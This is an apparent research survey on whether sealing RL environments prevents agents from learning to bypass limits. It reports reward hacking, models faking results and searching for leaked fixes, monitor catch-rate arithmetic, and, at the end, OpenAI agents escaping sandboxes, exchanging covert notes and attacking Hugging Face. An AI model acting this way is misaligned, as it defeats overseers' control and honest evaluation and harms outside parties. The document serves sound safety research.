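The behavior of the agents without a penalty largely matches the arithmetic. On the smallest map they found rewards, so wasted commands lowered their total reward, and training nearly eliminated those commands. On the largest map they hardly ever earned a reward, so almost nothing distinguished a wasted action from a useful one, as on a task that every rollout fails. Only 2 of the 576 possible choices of unit were usually valid there, and after training the agents still did about as badly as random choice would.

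Penalties stopped most of the invalid commands, but a penalty of 1 also kept the agents from earning any reward, even on the smallest map. Huang and Ontañón attribute this to reduced exploration. Penalising denied commands in a sandbox may carry the same risk, since an agent that avoids every possible refusal might also avoid legitimate searches and installations.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how discouragement spreads to legitimate uses of an action. In the survival game Craftax, going down a staircase is valid only when the agent is standing on one. Each failed try elsewhere lowers the action's logit. Because the network uses the same parameters in every situation, the logit also falls on staircases the agent has not yet reached. For a simplified model with n actions that start out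 equally likely, they prove that the probability of the action at its first valid use is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where K is the total discouragement that has accumulated. In their Craftax experiments, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The proof requires invalid actions to be strictly worse than the best valid one, so it would apply to an attempt that wastes time but not to one that costs nothing.

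### What happens when the mask or shield comes off

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask that blocked invalid commands. When the mask was removed, the agents could still harvest resources, but they issued far more invalid commands. On the smallest map they averaged 64 per game, compared with 2 for agents that had been free to try such commands in training and had gained nothing from them. Those agents had learned to avoid most invalid commands by trying them and failing, which the mask had prevented the others from doing.

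Zabounidis and colleagues found a sharper decline in Craftax. Their best-performing type of network scored 45.6 after training with a mask, but −0.9 when they removed the mask. The same network trained without a mask scored 43.9. They prevented the drop by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. It then scored 43.2 using its own predictions in place of the mask.

A similar effect occurs when a shield blocks actions that are legal but dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play two-player Snake, some with a shield that blocked moves likely to cause a collision. They then had each agent play 1,000 games without the shield. In the experiment that rewarded risky play, the agent trained without a shield won 870 games, and the agent trained with an ordinary shield won 698. Two other agents,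 which had been penalized for every move the shield blocked, won 776 and 741. They learned something about the danger from the penalties, but less than the unshielded agent learned from real collisions. With a shield in place, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result from continuing to train agents after removing the shield. After learning in six small grid worlds, agents that had never had a shield committed an average of 1,023 safety violations. Agents that lost their shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes averaged 502, and agents whose shield acted less and less often until it was off averaged 5. Gradual removal exposed the agents to a few bad outcomes at a time, which they learned to avoid.

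That method depends on the unsafe action lowering the agent's reward. In several of the grid worlds, a collision subtracted 1,000 points. But once the block is gone, a bypass may succeed and raise the reward. Gradually lifting a block on downloads during training would teach the agent to download the fix.

This difference limits how far the game results apply to language models, and there are others. The game agents began with no knowledge and chose from a fixed list, such as the 43 actions in Craftax. Before its first rollout, a language model has already been trained on text about file permissions and network errors, and it can interpret an instruction that forbids a command. Its initial attempt rate therefore depends on habits it already has, and it may learn more from one refusal than a game agent learns from thousands of failed moves. It could then generalize more broadly from that refusal,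 or it could learn precisely which sandbox refuses downloads and keep trying them elsewhere. The Snake agents also learned by estimating the value of each move, not by the policy gradients that GRPO uses, so the size of their decline is little guide to the size of any decline under GRPO.

The dependence on experience does carry over, because it comes from the update rule. A policy gradient can correct an attempt only if the agent makes it and the rollout scores differently from others. If a language model never tries a bypass in training, or tries one only on tasks where every rollout fails, the reward does not correct it. Its behaviour when a bypass becomes possible then depends on what it learned elsewhere.

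## Does removing the payoff stop the disposition from forming?

It seems natural to conclude that an agent will not develop a tendency to bypass constraints if doing so never raises reward during training. This conclusion depends on four claims.

1. Training makes a behaviour more likely when the behaviour goes along with above-average reward.
2. In a hardened environment, bypass attempts do not go along with above-average reward.
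3. The model had no tendency to try bypasses before the run began.
4. Nothing else that the run rewards makes bypass attempts more likely.

The two claims about reward are roughly right, apart from chance drift and the credit that a useless attempt can receive in a successful rollout. But they imply only that training will not directly strengthen the disposition, the model's tendency to try a bypass when one looks useful. Whether the model has that disposition at the end of the run also depends on the tendencies it started with and on how far its rewarded habits generalize, and hardening controls neither of these.

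### What the model brings to the run

Looking for an existing fix is often good engineering. A programmer who hits a bug in an open-source library will usually check whether a newer version has fixed it, and language models learn from a lot of text by such programmers. A model may therefore already be inclined to look for a fix when it starts its first rollout, without treating the older copy of the code as a limit.

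*MiMo-V2.6* gives two examples of this in repair tasks. Asked to fix how the testing tool pytest imports files on Windows, the model installed a newer release of pytest and read the source. Asked to fix a bug in the web framework Django, it read the change history of the original bug report. Xiaomi's developers noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments and worked on it before the main reinforcement-learning run. They created training examples in which the model reflects on the faulty step, revises it and carries on from the task description. They report that these examples improved the model's alignment but give no figures. The early experiments may have involved reinforcement learning, so they don't establish where the tendency came from.

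A model can also pick up the habit from another model. Xiaomi released a small model distilled from MiMo-V2.6, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's output. If a teacher's rollouts contain failed downloads followed by honest repairs, the student learns to attempt the downloads as well as make the repairs. A filter that checks only the final patches would let these rollouts through.

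Training in a hardened environment doesn't correct an inherited habit on tasks that every rollout fails, and Xiaomi's developers discard the rollouts from such tasks. An agent could therefore finish a run in perfectly sealed sandboxes and still be about as likely to search on hard tasks as it was at the start.

### Habits that spread

Agents have to learn not to give up at the first error. When a package fails to install, a good agent tries another permitted source, and when a tool is missing, it finds a substitute. Training rightly rewards this persistence, but an agent can mistake a refusal from a network proxy for the same kind of obstacle.

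A small model shows how persistence could spread to bypassing. Let u be the logit for trying another route around an ordinary obstacle, and u + v the logit for trying a route around a limit. The shared part, u, is general persistence, and v is whatever the model has learned about limits in particular. Both start at 0. Suppose 40 percent of rollouts meet an ordinary obstacle, where trying another route raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. Another 5 percent meet a limit, where trying to get around it wastes time and lowers the success rate by 5 points. The pushes on the two parameters are then in proportion to

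- u: 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1175
- v: −0.05 × 0.05 = −0.0025

The logit for trying to get around a limit therefore rises by 0.1175 − 0.0025 = 0.115, so bypass attempts become more common even though each one lowers the expected reward. The agent could in principle learn to treat limits differently, but the signal for doing so is nearly fifty times weaker than the signal for persistence.

The numbers are invented, and a real model may start out able to distinguish a missing package from a refusal. But the disposition could still grow this way in an environment where bypassing constraints never raises reward.

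Xiaomi's developers audited coding runs of MiMo-V2.6-Flash with and without a language-model grader that ranked the solutions that passed. Without the grader, the agents increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration specifically for the evaluation. Some of these workarounds probably helped pass tests, so the result doesn't clearly show a habit spreading without reward. It does suggest that pressure to pass pushes agents towards whatever might work, including changes nobody asked for.

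### Exploit rates before and after hardening

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four families of tasks: data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs, and reconstructing records from scattered files. Every task has an honest solution, but the sandbox also contains shortcuts, such as a metadata file with the answer or a required step that the agent can skip. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the result. The log is checked separately against fixed rules for six kinds of exploit, so a rollout can be both correct and exploitative.

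The comparison most relevant to training is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from supervised examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the environment in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but acknowledges that the models differ in their whole post-training, not only in reinforcement learning.

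The gap has at least three possible explanations. R1-Zero may have found flaws in its training environments and learned to exploit them. It may have learned persistence from sound rewards, and that persistence then carried over to exploits. Or V3's supervised examples may have taught it restraint that R1-Zero never acquired, in which case reinforcement learning may have added nothing. Testing the shared base model would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include that model.

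Other companies' models show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models also differ in capability and training data, so the comparisons add little evidence about the cause.

Thaman then made the tasks harder by adding data, tightening time and memory limits and adding hidden checks. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including these five:

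| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across models is. A zero exploit rate on manageable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model has no disposition to exploit. Thaman argues that the rise comes from the greater effort honest work requires, since the available exploits stayed the same. This is not quite certain, because the harder versions also contain more decoy files, and the hardened environment removes decoys, among other things.

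Some of the more detailed results are based on very few cases. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family, with six steps in each, so a single exploit would put a family's rate above 1 percent. Yet all four family rates reported for V3 are below 1 percent. The exploit rate jumped to 8.1 percent in chains of five tasks, which Thaman attributes to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent cannot check itself. With 13 models and five chains of each length, 8.1 percent is about five chains.

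Thaman hardened the environment with four measures that together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). Used alone, each measure lowered the exploit rate less, to 3.8 percent with stricter boundaries around the grader, 4.1 percent with reduced file access, 4.4 percent with checks on each step, and 5.2 percent with randomised intermediate outputs.

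This is good evidence that hardening removes opportunities, but it cannot show a changed disposition, because Thaman did not retrain the models. The same weights produced both rates. The exploit rate is roughly

(share of rollouts in which the agent meets a usable shortcut) × (probability that it takes the shortcut when it meets one).

Hardening lowers the share of rollouts with a usable shortcut. It didn't change the disposition, which is the probability of taking a shortcut when one is available, because no training occurred that could have altered it. In one log-analysis task, for example, o3 listed the task directory, found the grader's index of answers and copied them. When hardening removed that directory, o3 solved the task honestly. It would presumably go back to copying if the directory returned.

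### Searching where there is nothing to find

Gui's experiment comes closer to measuring the disposition, because it counts searches for an answer in a sandbox that contains none. He tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. He sorted the searches by how far they departed from ordinary work. The mildest used standard version-control commands to look for later commits. More serious ones checked Git's internal storage for commits that no branch pointed to, and the most serious scanned the disk outside the repository for newer source code or hidden tests.

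Nearly every model searched, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks, but some searched far more often than others. On the ten tasks from the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code on one. That one task was a build-system repair, and Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages there could more reasonably be considered ordinary engineering. Opus 4.8 also inspected packages on that task, and Gui recorded no other search by Opus on any of the 20.

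In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing bug in the Linux kernel. It reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and may leave the fix in it. It looked for leftover commits, tried to access the network, searched the disk for another copy of the kernel, and then returned to the task. GLM-5.3-Flash, working on FFmpeg, recalled that a published fix existed and tried to download it. It confirmed that the network was unavailable, looked for later commits, and then worked out a fix itself.

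Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in reinforcement-learning environments that leaked the answer. He does not test this, which would require comparing a model before and after such training. DeepSeek's remarks about how people build benchmarks fit his explanation, but the model could also have read about the problem, since public reports of this leak in SWE-bench date from 2025. The models used similar sequences of commands, possibly because they imitated one another or learned from the same Git documentation. The shortcut could also come from persistence learned in sound environments. The experiment itself may have encouraged searching too, because the agents could not edit or build the code and had little to do except read.

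MiMo-V2.6-Flash is the most informative of the eight models because Xiaomi has described its training. Xiaomi attacked and repaired its environments before training and gave confirmed hacks a reward of 0. The model still searched Gui's sandbox. On an FFmpeg task it tried the network, the temporary files and the whole disk, and on an LLVM task it looked for unreferenced commits.

This is some evidence against the idea that removing the payoff is enough, but it is weaker than it first appears. Xiaomi's hardening was probably incomplete, since Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on the main branch in almost a fifth of the coding tasks the company released. If the training run used those copies, some searches may have raised the reward. The model may also have searched more before its training.

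Some of what Gui counts as cheating may also not be cheating. His most serious category includes listing installed libraries and header files, which is routine in a C project. The instructions he describes tell the model that it is a coding agent and encourage it to use its tools, with no mention of a ban on looking for an existing fix. A model that looks for one may be taking a shortcut without knowingly breaking a rule.

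In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) varied network access and the instructions. They gave three open-weight models 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, and 113 longer tasks from DeepSWE, with three runs per task. They removed later commits from every sandbox. In half the conditions, they told the agent to build its own solution from the repository and not to use upstream code, later commits, memorised solutions or local caches. Three language-model judges read each rollout and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut. The attempt rates on SWE-bench Multilingual were as follows.

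| Model | Ordinary prompt, network on | Ordinary prompt, network off | With the instruction, network on | With the instruction, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 13.8% | 13.2% |

Turning the network off hardly changed how often agents tried a shortcut, but it reduced how often they succeeded, from between 44 and 79 percent of runs to between 24 and 34 percent. On DeepSWE with the network off, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted shortcuts in 56.6 percent of runs and never succeeded.

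The steady attempt rates do not prove that hardening fails to change behaviour. An agent finds out that the network is off only by trying it, so its first attempt should be about as likely in either condition. The models also received no training between the two conditions, so only their opportunities changed, as in Thaman's hardening result.

The rates also depend on a broad definition of a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues include writing code remembered from training, which Gui treats as honest. Memory presumably accounts for many of the successes with the network off, since the sandbox contained no later code. The judges agreed with human reviewers on 87.8 percent of attempts and 82.3 percent of successes, but the comparison covered only Qwen's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. Oddly, on DeepSWE the judges credited DeepSeek with more successful shortcuts when the network was off (24.0 percent)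 than when it was on (17.4 percent).

### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

Even a grader that never rewards a hack might strengthen the disposition to hack, because training also reinforces the reasoning that comes before an honest answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a reward hacker using only honest solutions. Their coding problems came with visible tests, one of which was wrong, and any solution with a special case written to satisfy a test counted as a hack.

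1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples. They read many of these by hand and removed two or three hacks that a language-model judge had missed.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples but deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. They call this change of prompt re-contextualization.

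The resulting model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell after training on honest answers with the instruction left in place.

They attribute this to the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. In one, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that a test expected the wrong answer, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote a correct function. With the instruction removed, training taught the model to think about passing faulty tests without being asked, and this apparently outweighed what it learned from the honest answers.

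Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Subliminal learning should largely disappear when a different model learns from the data, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

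Azarbal agreed with commenters that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. If hacking still rose, the written reasoning could not be the cause.

Turner thinks the result supports his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, not just the outcome. A commenter objected that the experiment tests a narrower claim, that training on a line of reasoning makes a model write such reasoning more often. Training favours whatever computation inside the network most easily produces the text, which may not be the one that originally produced it. The narrower claim is still worrying for hardening, since an agent that more often writes about getting around a limit is presumably more likely to try.

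In a hardened sandbox, an agent that considers a bypass, fails at it and then repairs the bug earns full reward, and training reinforces everything it wrote along the way. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues has an important similarity to this case but also large differences. It used supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples, with no failed rollouts to train against. Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains the agent on rollouts under the same prompt that produced them, so the closest match is the version of the experiment that kept the instruction, in which hacking fell.

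Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Their result matters more for a developer who generates rollouts under a prompt that stresses passing the tests, removes the prompt, and then trains another model on the successful rollouts.

Another commenter suggested that reinforcement learning with perfect rewards could increase hacking even with the same prompt, because it might teach a model to think about how others will grade its work, to care about scoring highly, or to change course when an approach stalls. Each habit helps with honest tasks but could also lead to a hack. Thaman's transcripts fit this suggestion. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit rationale, typically that the shortcut was more efficient or practical.

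Designers could try to withhold credit from the attempt while rewarding the repair. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar mechanism for malformed tool calls. The flagged tokens get no credit in rollouts with a positive advantage, and a larger penalty than other tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. A training system could treat denied network requests the same way, using the proxy's log to find them. This would correct the visible attempt without changing the reasoning behind it.

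### Training matched models

A direct test would compare three copies of one model. One copy trains in environments with a known hole, another trains on the same tasks with the hole closed, and the third gets no further training. Researchers then give all three unfamiliar tasks, some with a working bypass and some without, and count attempted bypasses as well as successful ones. If the copy trained without the hole attempts fewer bypasses than the untrained copy, hardened training weakens the disposition. If it attempts more, habits learned from honest work have carried over into bypassing. The difference between the two trained copies measures the effect of the hole.

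Some of the tasks would have to be ones the models can barely solve, since both Gui and Thaman found more shortcuts on harder tasks. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because how often a model tries to bypass a constraint can drift by chance when trying doesn't lower its reward.

Thaman's two DeepSeek models differ in too many ways to serve as this test, and Gui's eight models have different origins and mostly unknown environments. Ludwig and colleagues compared sandboxes rather than training runs. Their results show that many current models have the disposition and that closing holes at test time doesn't remove it, but not whether doing so during training would have prevented it.

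### Limits that are only instructions

Some limits exist only as instructions in the prompt. For example, an agent may be allowed to use the network to install packages but told not to look up the fix. When the sandbox also blocks the lookup, obedient and disobedient agents earn almost the same reward, so the reward gives the agent hardly any reason to obey. The agent might learn to respect limits, or it might learn that limits are enforced and not worth testing. Both lessons are consistent with every rollout in a hardened environment, and they lead to different behaviour only when the environment doesn't enforce an instruction.

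Commercial harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, contain many instructions that the task reward doesn't measure. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that agents trained in them may ignore those instructions. Xiaomi's developers trained with stripped-down harnesses instead, which made the reward match the instructions better but gave the model less practice at following rules that nobody checks.

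The most common type of exploit in Thaman's benchmark, at 31 percent, was skipping steps that the instructions required or faking their results. In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the submission checker, which only required three numbers and a model file. It then invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file, explaining that time was short and a valid submission had priority.

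Instructions can still be very effective. In Ludwig and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to work independently cut attempts to look up the fix on SWE-bench Multilingual by 45 to 78 percentage points. It worked even with the network on, when those attempts would often have succeeded. Under the instruction, Qwen's success rate was 76.9 percent, the same as under the ordinary prompt with the network off, compared with 89.6 percent when it was free to look things up. Many of the original attempts therefore seem to have happened because the models had no rule against them, rather than because they were willing to break one.

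In 9 to 14 percent of runs, agents tried a shortcut despite the instruction, which is better evidence of a disposition to bypass limits. That figure is uncertain because human reviewers agreed with the judges less often in these conditions, and because the instruction forbids using remembered code, which a model may do inadvertently. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that prompts complement strict isolation but cannot replace it.

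To reward obedience directly, a designer has to include tasks where disobeying is possible, detect it and withhold the reward. Suppose a forbidden lookup always produces a passing patch, and a monitor that catches the lookup sets the reward to 0. If the monitor catches a share d of lookups and the agent solves the task honestly with probability H, obeying pays at least as well when

d ≥ 1 − H.

The monitor has to catch only 10 percent of lookups on a task that the agent solves 90 percent of the time, but 98 percent on a task that it solves 2 percent of the time. Easy tasks are therefore by far the safest place to teach an agent to obey an unenforced instruction. But the incentive to break such instructions is strongest on hard tasks, and obedience learned on easy ones may not carry over.

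## What happens in a training run when one hole goes unnoticed?

Suppose the designers of the bug-fix environment have missed a hole, and one rollout in 10,000 finds it and passes the tests through it. If ε is that rate and N is the number of rollouts, the probability that at least one of them succeeds through the hole is

P = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With 20,000 rollouts, the probability P that at least one finds the hole is about 86 percent. Xiaomi's training steps used about 25,000 rollouts each, so a run with steps that large would probably find the hole in its first step.

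N counts only the rollouts that could reach the hole. If the flaw is in the tests for one task, and that task supplies one rollout in 100, then only 200 of 20,000 rollouts can reach it and P is about 2 percent. But all 20,000 can reach a flaw in software that every sandbox shares, such as a package server. The formula also assumes that rollouts search independently, which is false if one agent can leave information for another.

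### From one discovery to a habit

Suppose the agent first finds the hole while working on a bug it cannot fix. In a group of eight rollouts, seven fail and one passes by using the hole. When a share p of a group passes, each passing rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This is largest when only one rollout passes, where it equals √(K − 1) for a group of K, or about 2.65 for a group of eight. (Zarov and colleagues give the negative of this value, −√(K − 1), as GRPO's lower bound.) The first use of the hole therefore gets the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of that size, just as a lone real fix for a hard bug would.

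From there, the habit could grow faster and faster, as a simple model illustrates. In this model, x is the share of rollouts on hopeless tasks that use the hole, and using it is a single choice with its own logit. While x is small, a group with any success nearly always has just one, so the expected push on the logit is about 2.65x. A given push also changes x less when x is small, so x grows at a rate proportional to x². Each tenfold rise then takes a tenth as long as the one before. If going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes 900 training steps, reaching 1 in 100 takes another 90.

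The exploit rate would therefore look flat for a long time and then climb steeply. An auditor who reads 500 random rollouts has about a 5 percent chance of seeing the exploit when it occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 39 percent, but by then the run is about nine-tenths of the way through the time it takes to reach 1 in 100. Real runs are less smooth, because a few chance exploits can speed up the climb and a stretch without any can delay it.

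This happens fastest on hard tasks. Agents tend to look for a workaround when they are stuck, so ε is higher there. Honest attempts also fail, so only the exploit earns credit. If the other seven rollouts had fixed the bug, all eight would have passed and the exploit would have had an advantage of 0. More generally, the pull towards a hole that always works is proportional to the share of honest attempts that fail, so an agent that learns to fix a class of bugs before it finds the hole has little to gain from using it on those bugs.

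A monitor that catches some uses of the hole and sets their reward to 0 slows the spread but doesn't reverse it. On a task the model can't solve legitimately, a use that gets past the monitor is still the only success in its group, so its advantage is still 2.65. Catching 90 percent of uses makes the spread take about ten times as long.

Penalizing caught rollouts can make training discourage the hole instead of reinforcing it. If a caught rollout scores below an honest failure, it is the one low score in a group of zeros, and its advantage is −2.65. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is the same whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. While uses are rare, the monitor must catch more than half of them before training discourages the hole. A harsher penalty lowers that threshold only without the division, as in Dr. GRPO.

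### Why Qwen 3 hardly learned to hack

Researchers found it surprisingly difficult to make a rewarded exploit dominate a model's behavior, even though the arithmetic above suggests that one eventually will. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate exploit. Each kind has its own flawed grader. A secure grader scores the same answers, and the gap between the two rewards measures the hacking. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the flaw.

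EleutherAI trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings, and gave the models either a single attempt or several with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the run that EleutherAI illustrates, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from honest attempts that were faulty but passed because the flawed grader's tests were too weak to reject them.

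A very low starting rate would explain part of this. In the simple model, an exploit that begins at 1 in 100,000 takes ten times as long to spread as one that begins at 1 in 10,000, and the run may end first. Prompting the model to hack raises the starting rate. There were also only 29 problems on average for each kind of exploit, and a model that learned each kind separately would have had to discover all 26.

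EleutherAI's explanation is that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one problem to another. A second experiment supports this. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the unfamiliar exploits, so they were about equally able to hack. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent, so only GPT-OSS had acquired much of a general habit of hacking.

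So a hole that raises reward may go nearly unused throughout a modest training run. Counting on this would be risky, because the reinforcement-learning runs used small models and EleutherAI had not yet shown whether GPT-OSS would learn to hack under reinforcement learning.

### False scores and lost learning

Some holes would also turn up far more often than once in 10,000 rollouts. Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on the repository's main branch in 519 of Xiaomi's 2,698 released coding tasks. If a run drew evenly on all 2,698 tasks and the agent looked at that branch in one rollout in 100, it would find the answer about 38 times in 20,000 rollouts. Either the released copies differ from the ones used in training, or Xiaomi's hack agent missed an easy-to-find leak.

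While such a hole is open, the average reward overstates what the agent has learned. In one of Avalon-M1's chemistry environments, the agent had to name ingredients that could be used to make a given compound. Submitting the compound as its own ingredient scored 0.67, while wrong answers from real attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. A developer comparing those scores would have rated an agent that used this exploit above one that tried the problem and got it wrong.

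False scores can also change what the agent practises. Zarov and colleagues' training system chooses environments by how fast their scores are changing, on the reasonable assumption that fast change means learning. Scores also change fast when an agent is learning to exploit a hole, so such a system would give it more rollouts in the broken environment.

The hole also reduces the credit that honest work receives. In a group of eight where one rollout repairs a difficult bug and the other seven fail, the repair has an advantage of 2.65. If four of the seven instead pass by exploiting the hole, five rollouts succeed and the repair's advantage falls to 0.77. If all seven exploit it, every reward is 1 and the agent learns nothing from the repair.

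Developers can correct false scores by regrading the saved work and make up for lost learning with more training. The bypassing behavior that training reinforced is harder to remove. Once someone closes the hole, every rollout on a task the agent cannot solve legitimately fails again, whether or not the agent tries the bypass, so training does not correct the behavior on the tasks where the agent learned it fastest.

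### Exploits that earned reward at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an attack its models had carried out against Hugging Face the month before. The investigators also reviewed the reinforcement-learning runs that had produced those models and found holes that the models had been rewarded for exploiting.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. A flaw let the agent write files into the environment that held the library, and it used those files to reach the original program. It copied the program into its submission and received a positive reward. OpenAI reports that training then reinforced the behaviour.

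Another agent had to edit a post on a simulated social network so that it showed a particular update time. The interface offered no way to set the time, so the task could not be solved as intended. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to change the time directly. It also received a positive reward. OpenAI's staff try to repair such tasks, but they say unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every problem in a large run can be solved as intended.

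OpenAI's investigators had models review the written reasoning from past runs. Agents cheated more over the runs that contributed to the incident, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in version history. In one of those runs, agents also probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

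This is the most direct evidence so far that holes that raise reward shape a large commercial training run. However, OpenAI did not train a matched model with the holes closed, so it cannot say how much of the rise came from rewarded exploits and how much from growing skill or persistence. OpenAI believes that the communication habit began as a generalisation from legitimate training, in which agents earned reward by cooperating through an official tool, and that training reinforced it later.

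### From a missing file to an attack on Hugging Face

The events that led to the attack began in training, when agents lacked a file. OpenAI's sandboxes could not reach public package registries directly, so agents installed software through a package server inside the company's network, using credentials that many sandboxes shared.

| Dates in 2026 | Setting | What the agents did | How OpenAI's staff responded |
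|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Training | One tried to reach outside files through the package server and failed. Another left a note there asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | The report describes no response at this stage |
| 26 May | Research runs | Agents reached the internet through the server, partly with information from the notes | A team noticed some of the activity around this time |
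| 26 June to 5 July | Evaluation | Agents took administrator control of the server, which later became unavailable | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation on 27 June but let it continue. They took the server offline on 5 July |
| 8–13 July | Evaluation | Agents found a new way to leave notes and a new way out, then broke into Hugging Face | Staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed signals. The July events also show displacement, in which agents blocked from one route find another. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the server, removed the shared credentials and blocked the flawed functions. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

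The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never produced a correct answer in OpenAI's attempts. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents were thus about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as one that some model had solved.

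Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

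The agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions online, but METR's researchers concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR's researchers understand, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. If so, the agents already had a cheat that would have scored, and they carried out the attack because they were wrong about the scorer. An agent's choices depend on the reward it expects, and closing a hole changes that expectation only if the agent notices.

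METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. The researchers' counts are estimates, and they did not examine the earlier incidents in training.

An evaluation doesn't update a model, so nothing that happened in July made the models more likely to repeat it. The incident reveals the disposition they already had. The model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had trained while the notes and the internet route were available, so training probably contributed to its disposition. But the incident cannot show which rewards contributed, or whether a model trained without those holes would have stayed in its sandbox.

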